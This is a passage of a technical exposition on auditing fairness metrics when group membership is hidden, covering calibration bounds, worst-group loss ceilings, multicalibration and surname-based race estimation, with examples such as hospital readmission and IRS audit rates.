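The hospital's model is already perfectly calibrated overall, but an auditor could also check calibration on every subgroup that the features can define. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that needs no list of protected groups and that Meta uses in hundreds of production models. Such a method can correct errors in subgroups defined by the features, but it would find none in population B, because 30% of the patients in every such subgroup return, exactly as the model predicts.

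### Would a more accurate model help?

Accuracy does help, because a model that makes few errors has few to concentrate in one group. The mean squared error, MSE, is the average of (f(X) − Y)², which the auditor can calculate without group labels. It splits into a part for members and a part for everyone else:

MSE = P(g) · E[(f(X) − Y)² | g = 1] + (1 − P(g)) · E[(f(X) − Y)² | g = 0]

The second part cannot be negative, so the average squared error among members is at most MSE / P(g). The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, which gives

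within-group error ≤ √(MSE / P(g))

The same limit applies to the within-group calibration error, because averaging the individual errors at each score cannot make them larger. To calculate this limit, the auditor needs the group's share, which cannot be determined from X and Y but might be available from a census or survey. The proxy bound of Bharti and colleagues gives the same limit if the proxy assigns nobody to the group.

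| MSE | Group share 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.45 | no information |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.50 | no information | no information |
| 0.21 | 0.65 | no information | no information | no information |

Predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1, and the limit is informative only when the MSE is smaller than the group's share. The hospital's model has an MSE of 0.21, just above the group's share of 0.2, so the limit is uninformative. Even with an MSE of 0.01, the predictions for a group with a 5% share could be up to 45 percentage points off.

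If the model is unbiased overall, the errors inside and outside the group must cancel out, and the limit is multiplied by √(1 − P(g)). This lowers the limit by 29% for a group that makes up half the population, but by under 3% for one that makes up 5%.

No formula that uses only the MSE and the group's share can give a tighter limit. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for everyone in a group with a 4% share, all of whom have the outcome, and is exactly right about everyone else. The model's MSE is 0.01, so the limit is 0.5, which equals the group's actual error.

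But the auditor has every prediction and outcome, not just the MSE. To find the worst possible underprediction for a group of a given size, the auditor can pick the people whose outcomes most exceed their predictions and average those differences. Picking the people whose predictions most exceed their outcomes gives the worst possible overprediction. If the auditor knows nothing about the group except its size, these two averages are the ends of the identification range.

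For example, a much more accurate model might give 5,000 patients a score of 0.05 and another 5,000 a score of 0.95, with both scores calibrated. The group of 2,000 with the worst underprediction would consist of all 250 low-scoring patients who return and 1,750 of the high-scoring patients who return. Their average error would be 0.16, compared with the formula's limit of 0.49. But a group of 200 could consist entirely of low-scoring patients who return, with an error of 0.95. Calculating the exact range therefore tightens the bound considerably for the larger group but hardly at all for the smaller one.

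MSE can also be low because the outcome is rare. If 1% of people have a disease and a model gives everyone a score of 0.01, its MSE is about 0.01. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the formula allows an error of up to 0.45, although the exact maximum is 0.19. A model that looks very accurate could therefore predict a 1% risk for a group whose true risk is 20%.

### The case for expecting calibration anyway

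Population B might seem contrived, and there is a reasonable argument that good models tend to be calibrated on groups without anyone checking. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) compares a model with the best possible predictor that sees both X and the group label. The model's excess risk is the amount by which its average loss exceeds that predictor's. For squared error, the paper's proof shows that a group's calibration error is at most √(excess risk / P(g)). This limit is tighter than the one from the MSE because it excludes the noise that no predictor could remove.

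The auditor can't calculate this limit, because it depends on which population is the real one. In population A, the best predictor also gives everyone 0.3, so the excess risk and the limit are both zero. In population B, the best predictor gives members 0.9 and others 0.15, so the excess risk is 0.09 and the limit is 0.67, not far above the true error of 0.6. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one generally cannot determine a model's excess risk from experimental data.

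They also break the excess risk into parts. With squared error, more data and a more flexible model can remove every part except the variation in the best predictor's scores among people with the same features. This remainder is zero when X reveals the group. In population B it is the entire excess risk of 0.09, so no model built from X could do better than the hospital's.

Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Leaving out the group attribute made the scores only slightly less calibrated across groups. This is evidence that ordinary training often produces calibrated scores, and it should make an auditor less worried about a well-built model. But they could check this only because the dataset has group labels, and they expect the result to hold when the features approximately predict the group. An auditor with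 only X and Y cannot tell whether the features predict the group.

### What breaks the impossibility

If X determines membership, the auditor can pick out the members and calculate their average error, and a guarantee can cover a very large collection of such groups at once. If X does not determine membership, the auditor needs some information that connects the group to the outcomes or to the features.

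Outcomes for about 20 randomly chosen members of the group would almost certainly distinguish population A from population B, which a million unlabelled records could not do. About 6 of the 20 would return in A and about 18 in B. To find 20 members, the hospital would need to ask roughly 100 patients, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't.

A proxy with a known error rate can bound the error without any labelled outcomes, but only if it carries information about the group. In the hospital example, the most accurate proxy that uses only X classifies every patient as a non-member. It is wrong for 20% of patients, and the bound it gives is no better than the one from the MSE.

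A proxy that draws on something outside X, such as surnames, could do more. Kurbucz shows that a membership score of this kind can identify the outcome gap exactly, under strong assumptions. The score must be calibrated among people with the same features. Among people with the same features and the same true membership, the average outcome must also not vary with the score. A score based partly on address would fail the second condition if people who live far from a clinic return to hospital more often, whatever their group.

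Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, study the reverse problem, where X determines the groups but individual outcomes are missing. In one of their settings, an auditor has two pools of people and knows what fraction of each has the outcome. The auditor can work out the multicalibration error from the difference between the pools, provided that people with the outcome have the same mix of features in both pools, and so do people without it.

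Similar algebra works when group labels are missing. Suppose members make up 80% of the patients at one clinic and 10% at another, and the model's predictions are on average 45 points too low at the first and 7.5 points too high at the second. If the model's average error for members is the same at both clinics, and likewise for non-members, solving two equations shows that the predictions are 60 points too low for members and 15 points too high for non-members, as in population B. But the two averages cannot show whether that assumption is true, and the answer will be wrong if the members at one clinic are sicker than those at the other.

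### Comparison with approval gaps

Approval gaps are hard to measure for the same reason. No dataset records group membership together with the other variable in the criterion. The gap closest to calibration is the difference in predictive value between groups, such as the difference in the share of approved borrowers who repay. Kallus and colleagues extend their results to this gap by swapping the roles of the decision and the outcome.

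For a model that is calibrated overall, a gap of this kind at a given score converts directly into a calibration error:

group's error at the score = outcome gap at the score × share of non-members at the score

In population B the gap is 75 points and 80% of patients are non-members, so the calibration error is 80% of 75, or 60 points. An auditor who has a range for the gap at each score therefore also has one for the calibration error.

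Unlike calibration, demographic parity does not depend on outcomes. Suppose the hospital uses a fixed rule based on X to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. As with a lender's algorithm, the auditor could run the rule on a second dataset that has features and group labels, and would find that members get visits at the same rate as everyone else. The auditor still could not tell whether the model's predictions for those members are correct or 60 points too low, because X determines who gets a visit but not who returns to the hospital.

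## Guarantees that hold without knowing the groups

If a model met a fairness criterion for every possible set of people, it would also meet it for any hidden group, and an auditor would not need group labels. But for the main criteria, almost no useful model can do this.

### Requiring fairness for every possible group

A lender can satisfy demographic parity for every possible group only by approving everybody or nobody. Otherwise, the group of everyone it approved has an approval rate of 100% and everyone else has a rate of 0%, a gap of 100 points. (A lottery with the same odds for everyone would also pass if the auditor had to fix the groups before the draw.) Equalized odds is slightly less strict, because a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would pass. Its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate 0% in any group.

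Only a perfect predictor is unbiased on every group. Everyone with Y = 1 forms a group whose average outcome is 1, and no prediction can exceed 1, so an unbiased model must predict exactly 1 for each of them. Likewise, it must predict 0 for everyone with Y = 0. In the lending example, scores average 0.67 for the 600 applicants who would repay and 0.5 for the 400 who would not. The within-group errors are therefore 0.33 and 0.5, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated overall. Calibration on a group implies unbiasedness on it, so calibration on every group also requires perfect prediction.

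These groups are artificial, because nobody could have picked out their members in advance. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this "overfitting" a fairness constraint, since one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds, afterward, a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed a pattern, or those people may just have been lucky. They conclude that a learner should be judged only on groups that it could have identified efficiently from the data.

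Another option is to keep every group above a certain size, including hidden ones, and to promise less about them.

### A ceiling on loss for every large group

A loss measures how bad a prediction is for one person. It could be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Choose a minimum share α and sort everyone by loss. A group of exactly that share has the highest possible average loss if it consists of the people with the largest losses, and enlarging it only brings in people with smaller ones. Therefore

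E[loss | g = 1] ≤ CVaR(α), for every group with P(g) ≥ α

where CVaR(α), the conditional value at risk, is the average loss of the worst-off fraction α of the population. If the loss simply counts errors, the ceiling is the overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Overall error rate | Group share 50% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 25% | 100% |

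If a model makes 40 errors on 1,000 people, a group of 200 could contain all 40, for an error rate of 20% in that group. A group of 40 could consist entirely of people the model got wrong.

The auditor needs only predictions, outcomes and a lower limit on the group's share to calculate the ceiling. The ceiling covers even groups that depend on unrecorded attributes. No one could lower it without more information, because some group of that share reaches it. The hospital model gives every patient a 0.3 chance of returning, so its squared loss is 0.49 for patients who return and 0.09 for the rest. The ceiling for a group with a 20% share is 0.49. The hidden group's true loss is 0.21 in population A and 0.45 in population B. The auditor still can't tell the populations apart, but the ceiling is valid in both.

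The guarantee gives no protection to small groups, because a group whose share of the population is no larger than the overall error rate could have an error rate of 100%.

### Training a model to lower the ceiling

If the loss counts errors and the overall error rate is below α, the only way to lower the ceiling is to make fewer errors in total, which developers already try to do. Methods that aim to help the worst-off therefore use graded losses, which are larger for predictions that are further off.

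Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered services such as speech recognition in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Training for the lowest average loss gives a minority accent little weight. If its speakers get poor results and leave, the next round of training data contains even fewer of them, and the results get worse.

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains the model on the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. They measure distance by the average squared difference between the new weights and 1, and allow a distance of up to (1/α − 1)². A group with share α corresponds to a reweighting that gives its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else zero. For groups of up to half the population, this reweighting is within the allowed distance, so the group's loss can't exceed the worst-case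 loss. In effect, DRO ignores losses below a threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it.

This ceiling can be far looser than the one above. For a model with a 4% error rate and α = 20%, it is 82%, compared with 20% for the average over the worst-off fifth. Hashimoto and colleagues chose this distance because it is easy to optimize and did better in their tests than similar distances. They note that the ceiling is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, and loose when a group that does well on average contains a few people with very large losses.

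In a simulation with two groups, where users left in proportion to the errors they experienced, ordinary training usually made the model much less accurate for the minority after about 300 rounds. With DRO, its accuracy stayed at about 80%. The researchers also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and recruited 1,000 people online to retype tweets with them. They used these people's answers to simulate how users would come and go. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other tweets. But the researchers assigned the tweets, so the test measured how well the systems handled each dialect, not how its speakers would react.

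Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, objected that DRO may concentrate on noisy outliers, because people whose outcomes were recorded wrongly also have large losses. Their method adds a second model, the adversary, which uses each person's features and outcome to give more weight to the kinds of people for whom the first model does badly. They used a simple linear adversary, which can pick out broad regions of the data but not scattered individuals.

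They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, a dataset of law school admissions. They removed race and sex before training and used them only to evaluate the results. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. The table shows the lowest AUC of any group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
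|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The DRO column uses the version tuned for overall AUC, which did better than the original tuning on all three datasets. Adversarial reweighting helped the worst-off group slightly on Adult and LSAC but hurt it slightly on COMPAS. The smallest group on Adult gained more, rising from 0.875 to 0.942.

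Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the method fails on COMPAS partly because the features carry little information about race. A linear model predicted race from the features and outcome with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These figures are weak evidence, because when most people in a dataset belong to one race, guessing that race for everyone is also very accurate. The reviewers at NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, asked for a clear explanation of the COMPAS result and called it critically important. Noisy outcomes may also contribute. When the researchers corrupted outcomes in Adult, DRO with α = 20% deteriorated sharply once more than 20% of them were wrong.

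Later evidence is also mixed. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) proposes and tests a method that combines several sub-models with a DRO term. Giving that term more weight generally improved results for the worst-off group, though the gains soon levelled off, and overall error changed little. The method generally did well across several ways of grouping people by sensitive attributes. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that in classification, the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases, so improving results for that group may do little for disadvantaged communities.

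Worst-case training can help real groups, but a developer without labels cannot tell whether it has, as Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the groups it implicitly protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

### Why a low ceiling gives neither parity nor calibration

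A ceiling on loss limits how badly a model can do for a group but allows any difference between groups below that limit. A perfect predictor has zero loss for everyone, but it violates demographic parity if repayment rates differ between groups, as they do in the lending example.

Error rates can also differ greatly between groups under a low ceiling. Suppose a lender makes 40 errors among 1,000 applicants, and a group of 200 includes 40 people who would repay. If the lender wrongly refuses all 40 and makes no other mistakes, the group's overall error rate is 20%, which the ceiling allows. But its true positive rate is zero, compared with 100% for applicants outside the group.

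Lowering the ceiling can even make calibration worse. Suppose the hospital must give all patients the same score p, and 30% of them return. The calibrated score is 0.3, with a ceiling of 0.49 on the squared loss of any group with a 20% share. Raising p lowers the loss for patients who return and increases it for those who don't. The ceiling is lowest at p = 0.5, where everyone's loss is 0.25, so a developer who minimized it would give every patient a score 20 points too high on average. This would reduce the hidden group's error from 60 points to 40 in population B, but create a 20-point error in population A, where there was none.

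A ceiling on squared loss limits the within-group error to the square root of that ceiling, by the inequality between averages and squares used for the MSE. For a ceiling of 0.25, the limit is 0.5, which is very weak.

The two goals also diverged in tests by Lahoti and colleagues, who trained a model using group labels to narrow gaps in false positive rates. The gap between the sexes fell to 2–5 points, but on the Adult dataset the AUC for the worst-off group was 0.835, lower than with ordinary training.

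### Groups that the features define

The auditor can guarantee parity or calibration only by leaving out some groups. Suppose the collection G contains only groups whose membership anyone can compute from a person's recorded features, such as patients over 60 who smoke. These groups need not be defined by race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration for such collections, which could be as large as the set of all groups that a computer program of reasonable size can identify.

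Kearns and colleagues developed a similar idea for demographic parity and false positive rates. They imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, in which a classifier approves only Black men and white women:

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every Black woman and still show perfect parity in separate audits by race and by sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and propose auditing a large collection of subgroups. Their criterion limits each subgroup's share of the population times the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. If Black women are a quarter of the population and the overall approval rate is 50%, this product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. As with other share-weighted measures, the protection is weaker for small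 groups.

In their setting, the auditor sees the protected attributes and may not see the other features. An auditor without group labels has the opposite problem, but the same mathematics applies whichever columns define the groups.

A sample is enough to check such a collection because the number of records needed grows very slowly with the number of groups. For any one group, the sample average of g · (f(X) − Y) gets close to the true share-weighted error. The chance that at least one of many estimates is far off is at most the sum of the separate chances, and each of those shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. For a sample that played no part in training the model, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

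records sufficient = (2 / ε²) · ln(2|G| / δ)

where |G| is the number of groups, ε is the largest acceptable estimation error, and δ is the chance that any estimate misses by more. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one group needs about 74,000 records, and a million groups need about 350,000. For infinite collections, Kearns and colleagues replace the logarithm with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a collection can divide people up.

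The same formula shows why the auditor cannot include every possible group. A sample of n people contains 2ⁿ possible groups, and the logarithm of that number is about 0.69n. So even with the largest tolerance, ε = 1, the formula would require more than n records, whatever n is.

Learning a multicalibrated model takes more data than checking whether a model is unbiased. It takes even more when the model predicts several linked quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of hospital stay length. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that learning k linked quantities (with k at least 2) to error ε requires about ε^−(k+2) records, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error for all three hospital stay quantities therefore takes about 32 times as many records. The number of groups adds only a logarithmic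 term.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that when a model must predict outcomes one at a time, with no assumption about how they arise, its total multicalibration error over T rounds can be forced to grow at least as fast as T^(2/3). Three groups suffice if membership can depend on the prediction, as in a group of cases where the model predicted well above the true probability. Ordinary calibration is strictly easier, because known methods keep its error growing slightly more slowly than T^(2/3).

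These guarantees cover only the groups in G. If race is not computable from the features, a multicalibrated model may be badly calibrated by race, just as the hospital's model is for the hidden group in population B.

### The cost of searching for the worst group

An auditor with enough records may still be unable to find the group with the largest violation. Suppose a hospital records 40 yes-or-no features, and the auditor wants to check every group defined by a combination of them. Each definition can require, exclude or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁴⁰ groups, or about 12 billion billion. By the formula above, about 950,000 records are enough to estimate the errors for all of them. But a computer that checked a billion groups per second would need about 385 years to check them all.

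A cleverer search might avoid checking the whole list. Kearns and colleagues show that finding a violation of demographic parity is equivalent to a prediction problem in which the auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the attributes, using only rules that correspond to groups in G. If the classifier approves half of all people and some rule predicts its decisions with an accuracy of 50% + γ, then either the group picked out by the rule or everyone outside it has a share-weighted gap of at least γ/2. Conversely, any group with a share-weighted gap of γ gives a rule with an accuracy of at least 50% + γ. In the gerrymandering example, the rule "refuse Black women and approve everyone else" matches 75% of the decisions, so γ = 0.25. The share-weighted gap for Black women is 0.125, which equals γ/2.

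Computer scientists call this prediction problem weak agnostic learning, where "agnostic" means that no rule in the collection needs to fit the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm solves it in every case, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove the same equivalence for learning a multicalibrated predictor. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) extends the equivalence to auditing calibration for outcomes with more than two categories.

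These results concern the worst case, but ordinary methods such as logistic regression and boosting often find good rules in real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search a dataset on communities and crime for violations across all groups defined by a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes. They trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates on every group the search could find.

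But such a search gives stronger evidence when it finds a badly treated group than when it finds none. Anyone can confirm a reported violation on new records, while a search that finds nothing may have missed one. The auditor can therefore certify that no group in the collection is badly treated only if the search was exhaustive or used a method known to find the worst group.

### When the groupings themselves are disputed

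The hidden groups discussed so far are definite sets of people whose labels are missing, but for race there may be no correct set of labels to recover, as Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. South Asians could be a group of their own or part of a larger Asian group, and the accepted list of minorities varies with place and purpose. Race also has several dimensions, and self-identified race predicts voting better than observed race does. The researchers also ask who has the power to choose the categories, and warn that using them can entrench them. They therefore look for algorithms that are fair under any grouping without needing to know it.

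Their subject is software that reconstructs a sharp image from a blurred one. A program called PULSE had turned a low-resolution photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. In this setting the output has a race too, and fairness concerns whether it matches the original. One natural criterion is that every group should have the same representation rate:

P(output in c | original in c) is the same for every group c

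Jalal and colleagues prove that only perfect reconstruction satisfies this for every collection of groups. One way to see why is to include the group of all people. Its representation rate is 100% because every output is a picture of a person. Every other group's rate must therefore be 100% too.

They also argue that two ordinary groupings are enough to cause a conflict. Suppose an algorithm reconstructs 100 South Asian and 100 East Asian faces. From each subgroup, it reconstructs 80 faces as the correct subgroup, 10 as the other subgroup, and 10 as white. The share reconstructed in the correct group is 80% for each subgroup but 90% for Asians as a whole, because swaps between the subgroups no longer count as errors. Equal treatment would then require a rate for white people of 80% if the subgroups are counted separately and 90% if they are combined. The same conflict arises whenever the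 algorithm sometimes swaps the two subgroups, which is hard to avoid if the blurred images don't distinguish them.

The researchers propose a different criterion, conditional proportional representation:

P(output in c | y) = P(original in c | y), for every group c and every blurred image y

If two thirds of the original images that blur to the same image show dogs and one third show cats, the algorithm should produce a dog two thirds of the time. An algorithm that maximized accuracy would always produce a dog.

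Posterior sampling satisfies this criterion under every grouping. Given a blurred image, it draws an output at random from the distribution of originals that could have produced that image. The output and the original then have the same distribution, so they are equally likely to fall in any given group. No other algorithm has this property, because two distributions that give every possible group the same probability are identical.

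Jalal and colleagues tested an approximation of posterior sampling on 125 cats and 500 dogs, using an image model trained on data with the same proportions. These are the errors for images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels:

| | Cats reconstructed as dogs | Dogs reconstructed as cats |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |

Posterior sampling turns about as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats. In theory the numbers are equal, because for a given blurred image the original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution, so they can be swapped without changing their joint distribution. But equal numbers of errors mean a higher error rate for the smaller group, and in this experiment a cat was still nearly five times as likely as a dog to be reconstructed as the wrong animal.

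The guarantee also depends on information that auditors rarely have, because posterior sampling requires the true distribution of originals and an exact description of how the blurring works. Together these determine how group membership relates to the blurred images under any grouping, which is the kind of information the hospital's auditor lacked. If the image model was trained on a collection with too few Black faces, its samples will reproduce that shortage. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is difficult to verify without knowing the true distribution and the blurring process. An auditor could check one consequence of the criterion, that each group is as common among the outputs as among the originals, but would need group labels for both sets of images.

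Being fair under every grouping also has a moral drawback. Although it protects overlooked groups that lack the power to get a developer's attention, it rules out giving extra attention to historically oppressed groups. For a grouping chosen in advance, Jalal and colleagues show that sampling from a suitably reweighted population equalizes the representation rates. With cats and dogs, the developer would train the image model as if the two were equally common, which requires knowing which images show cats.

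## Estimating gaps from inferred group membership

Auditors who lack group labels usually report one estimated gap instead of a range. They use names and addresses to calculate each person's probability of belonging to each racial group, then combine those probabilities with the decisions. Each method of combining them relies on a different assumption about how race, these proxies and the decisions are related, so the same records can give quite different gaps.

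### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It began in health research, and federal regulators relied on it in their 2013 case against the auto lender Ally Bank. BISG combines the census tables on the racial make-up of common surnames and of neighbourhoods. For someone with surname s who lives in census tract t, the probability of belonging to race r is proportional to

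P(r | s) · P(r | t) / P(r)

The auditor calculates this for every race and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula divides by P(r), the race's national share, because both tables already reflect how common that race is, and multiplying them alone would count this twice.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give the 2010 census shares for one tract in Autauga County, Alabama. Suppose an applicant there has a surname whose bearers nationally are 50% Black and 45% White. (The surname is hypothetical, and the national shares are round figures.)

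| | Surname | Tract | Nation | Surname × tract ÷ nation | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45% | 86% | 64% | 0.605 | 58.7% |
| Black | 50% | 10% | 12% | 0.417 | 40.4% |
| Hispanic | 3% | 2% | 16% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 3% | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The address lowers the probability that the applicant is Black only from 50% to 40%, because the tract is 10% Black, which is close to the national average.

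The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are independent among people of the same race. This is roughly true for many names, but it can fail because the census categories are coarse. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. BISG also assumes that the census tables describe the people in the audit.

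McCartan and colleagues used surnames and census blocks to predict the most likely race of each of a million North Carolina voters, and about 80% of the predictions matched what the voters had reported. They consider calibration more important than accuracy for estimating gaps, and the formulas below assume calibrated race probabilities.

### Three estimates from the same records

Suppose there are two groups, a and b, and p is a person's probability of belonging to group a.

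Thresholding gives each person at most one group label. The auditor picks a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.8, assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above the cut-off, and drops everyone else. The auditor then compares the groups' approval rates in the ordinary way.

Weighting splits each person between the groups, so an applicant with p = 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a member of group a and 0.6 of a member of group b:

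approval rate of group a = sum of p over approved applicants ÷ sum of p over all applicants

This is the default in the bias-measurement system that *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes.

Regression fits a straight line to the decisions, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for denial, with p on the horizontal axis. The height of the line at p = 1 is the estimated approval rate for group a, the height at p = 0 is the estimated rate for group b, and the slope is the estimated gap.

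In the earlier example, two towns have 1,000 applicants each. The lender approves 70% of applicants in town 1, where p is 0.95, and 50% in town 2, where p is 0.05. Thresholding treats all of town 1 as group a and all of town 2 as group b. Weighting assigns group a 95% of the 700 approvals in town 1 and 5% of the 500 in town 2, or 690 approvals among 1,000 people. In the regression, the approval rate rises by 20 points as p rises by 0.9, so it rises by 22.2 points as p goes from 0 to 1.

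| | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 69.0% | 51.0% | 18 points |
| Thresholding | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20 points |
| Regression | 71.1% | 48.9% | 22.2 points |

All three gaps lie inside the range of 10 to 30 points that follows from the records without any assumptions.

### What each estimate assumes

Weighting gives the true gap if the decision is conditionally independent of race given the proxies. In the two towns, the decision would then depend on where people live, and race would make no further difference.

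Regression gives the true gap if the decision is independent of the proxies given race. Under that assumption, the lender approves 71.1% of group a and 48.9% of group b in both towns, so approval depends on race and the town makes no further difference. The lender behaves in nearly opposite ways in these two populations, yet both produce exactly the same records.

Thresholding has no comparable justification. It is exact if every label is correct, and otherwise only if its errors happen to cancel.

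Unlabelled data can sometimes refute the regression assumption, so McCartan and colleagues go slightly too far in calling their version "not testable in observed data". If the lender had approved 99% of applicants in town 1, the regression would put group a's approval rate at 102%, which is impossible. With three or more towns, the approval rates should also lie on a straight line when plotted against p. But a perfect straight line would not confirm the assumption, because something else about the towns, such as income, could make approval rates follow racial composition. Nothing in the unlabelled records can test the weighting assumption, because any set of town-level approval rates is compatible with equal treatment inside each town.

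Sometimes an auditor knows enough about how a decision was made to choose between weighting and regression on surnames. Weighting is exact for an algorithm if the race probabilities account for every input the algorithm uses. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who reads job applications on paper and can only guess at race from names and addresses. Weighting is also appropriate here if the auditor uses the same information, but regression on surnames would give wrong estimates because the names affect the decision. For a bank that looks at credit histories, neither method's assumption is likely to hold exactly, because wealth differs between neighbourhoods and between racial groups within a neighbourhood.

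### When the truth lies between two estimates

If both assumptions fail in the same direction, the true gap lies between the weighted and regression estimates. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proves this by relating each estimate's error to a covariance. With g = 1 for members of group a and 0 for others, the relations for an approval gap are

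true gap − weighted gap = E[Cov(g, D | p)] / (P(a) · P(b))

regression gap − true gap = E[Cov(p, D | g)] / Var(p)

The covariance in the top line is positive if, among people with the same proxies, the lender tends to approve members of group a more often than others. The covariance in the bottom line is positive if, among people of the same race, the lender tends to approve people more often when their proxies indicate group a. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high. If both are negative, the reverse is true.

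Suppose the lender approved 670 of the 950 members of group a in town 1 (71%) and 30 of the 50 members of group b (60%). In town 2 it approved 30 of the 50 members of group a (60%) and 470 of the 950 members of group b (49%). Group a has the higher approval rate in each town, and both groups have higher approval rates in town 1 than in town 2. Both covariances are positive, and the true gap of 20 points lies between 18 and 22.2. In the population with a 30-point gap, the lender approved every member of group a in town 2 but only 74% of them in town 1. The covariance with the proxies is then negative, so the regression estimate is too low.

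The two estimates also have a fixed relation to each other:

weighted gap = regression gap × Var(p) / (P(a) · P(b))

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in group membership that the proxies explain. It is 0.81 for the two towns, and 81% of 22.2 is 18. Because the fraction can't be negative, the two estimates always have the same sign, so their agreement is not evidence about which group the lender favours. An auditor who assumes that the true gap lies between them is also assuming that their sign is correct.

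For small, scattered groups, the fraction can be tiny. Suppose a group makes up 3% of applicants in half the neighbourhoods and 1% in the other half, and the lender's approval rate for its members is 20 percentage points lower than for others in every neighbourhood. The fraction is about 0.005, so weighting would give an estimated gap of 0.1 points. Regression would give the right answer in theory, but its estimate would depend on a 0.4-point difference in approval rates between the two kinds of neighbourhood. An unrelated difference of one point would shift that estimate by 50 points.

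### Racial gaps in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) combined these two estimates to bound the racial gap in IRS audit rates. They used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014, and calculated race probabilities with a version of BISG that adds first names.

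They found that the audit rate was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others. The overall rate was 0.54%. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The ratio of 0.81 to 1.34 implies that names and addresses explained about 60% of the variation in whether a taxpayer was Black.

The gap could be partly because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and people who claim it are audited more often. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. In simulations, a system that looked for the most underreported tax of any kind would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the IRS's choice to focus on wrongly claimed credits.

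Elzayn and colleagues report that Kallus and colleagues' assumption-free range could not show whether the audit rate was higher or lower for Black taxpayers. The study's conclusion about the direction of the gap therefore depends on the signs of the two covariances. The researchers matched some of the returns to self-reported race and found that both covariances appeared to have the required signs. This makes the finding much stronger than one that rests on unlabelled data alone. Someone auditing a bank, for example, would need similar evidence to use the method, because the covariances could have different signs there.

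### Which way the errors go

Before 2019, several studies had found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps, but nobody had explained why. Chen and colleagues used two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 people each to work out the errors of thresholding and weighting. Group a makes up 70% of the high-income neighbourhood and 30% of the low-income one.

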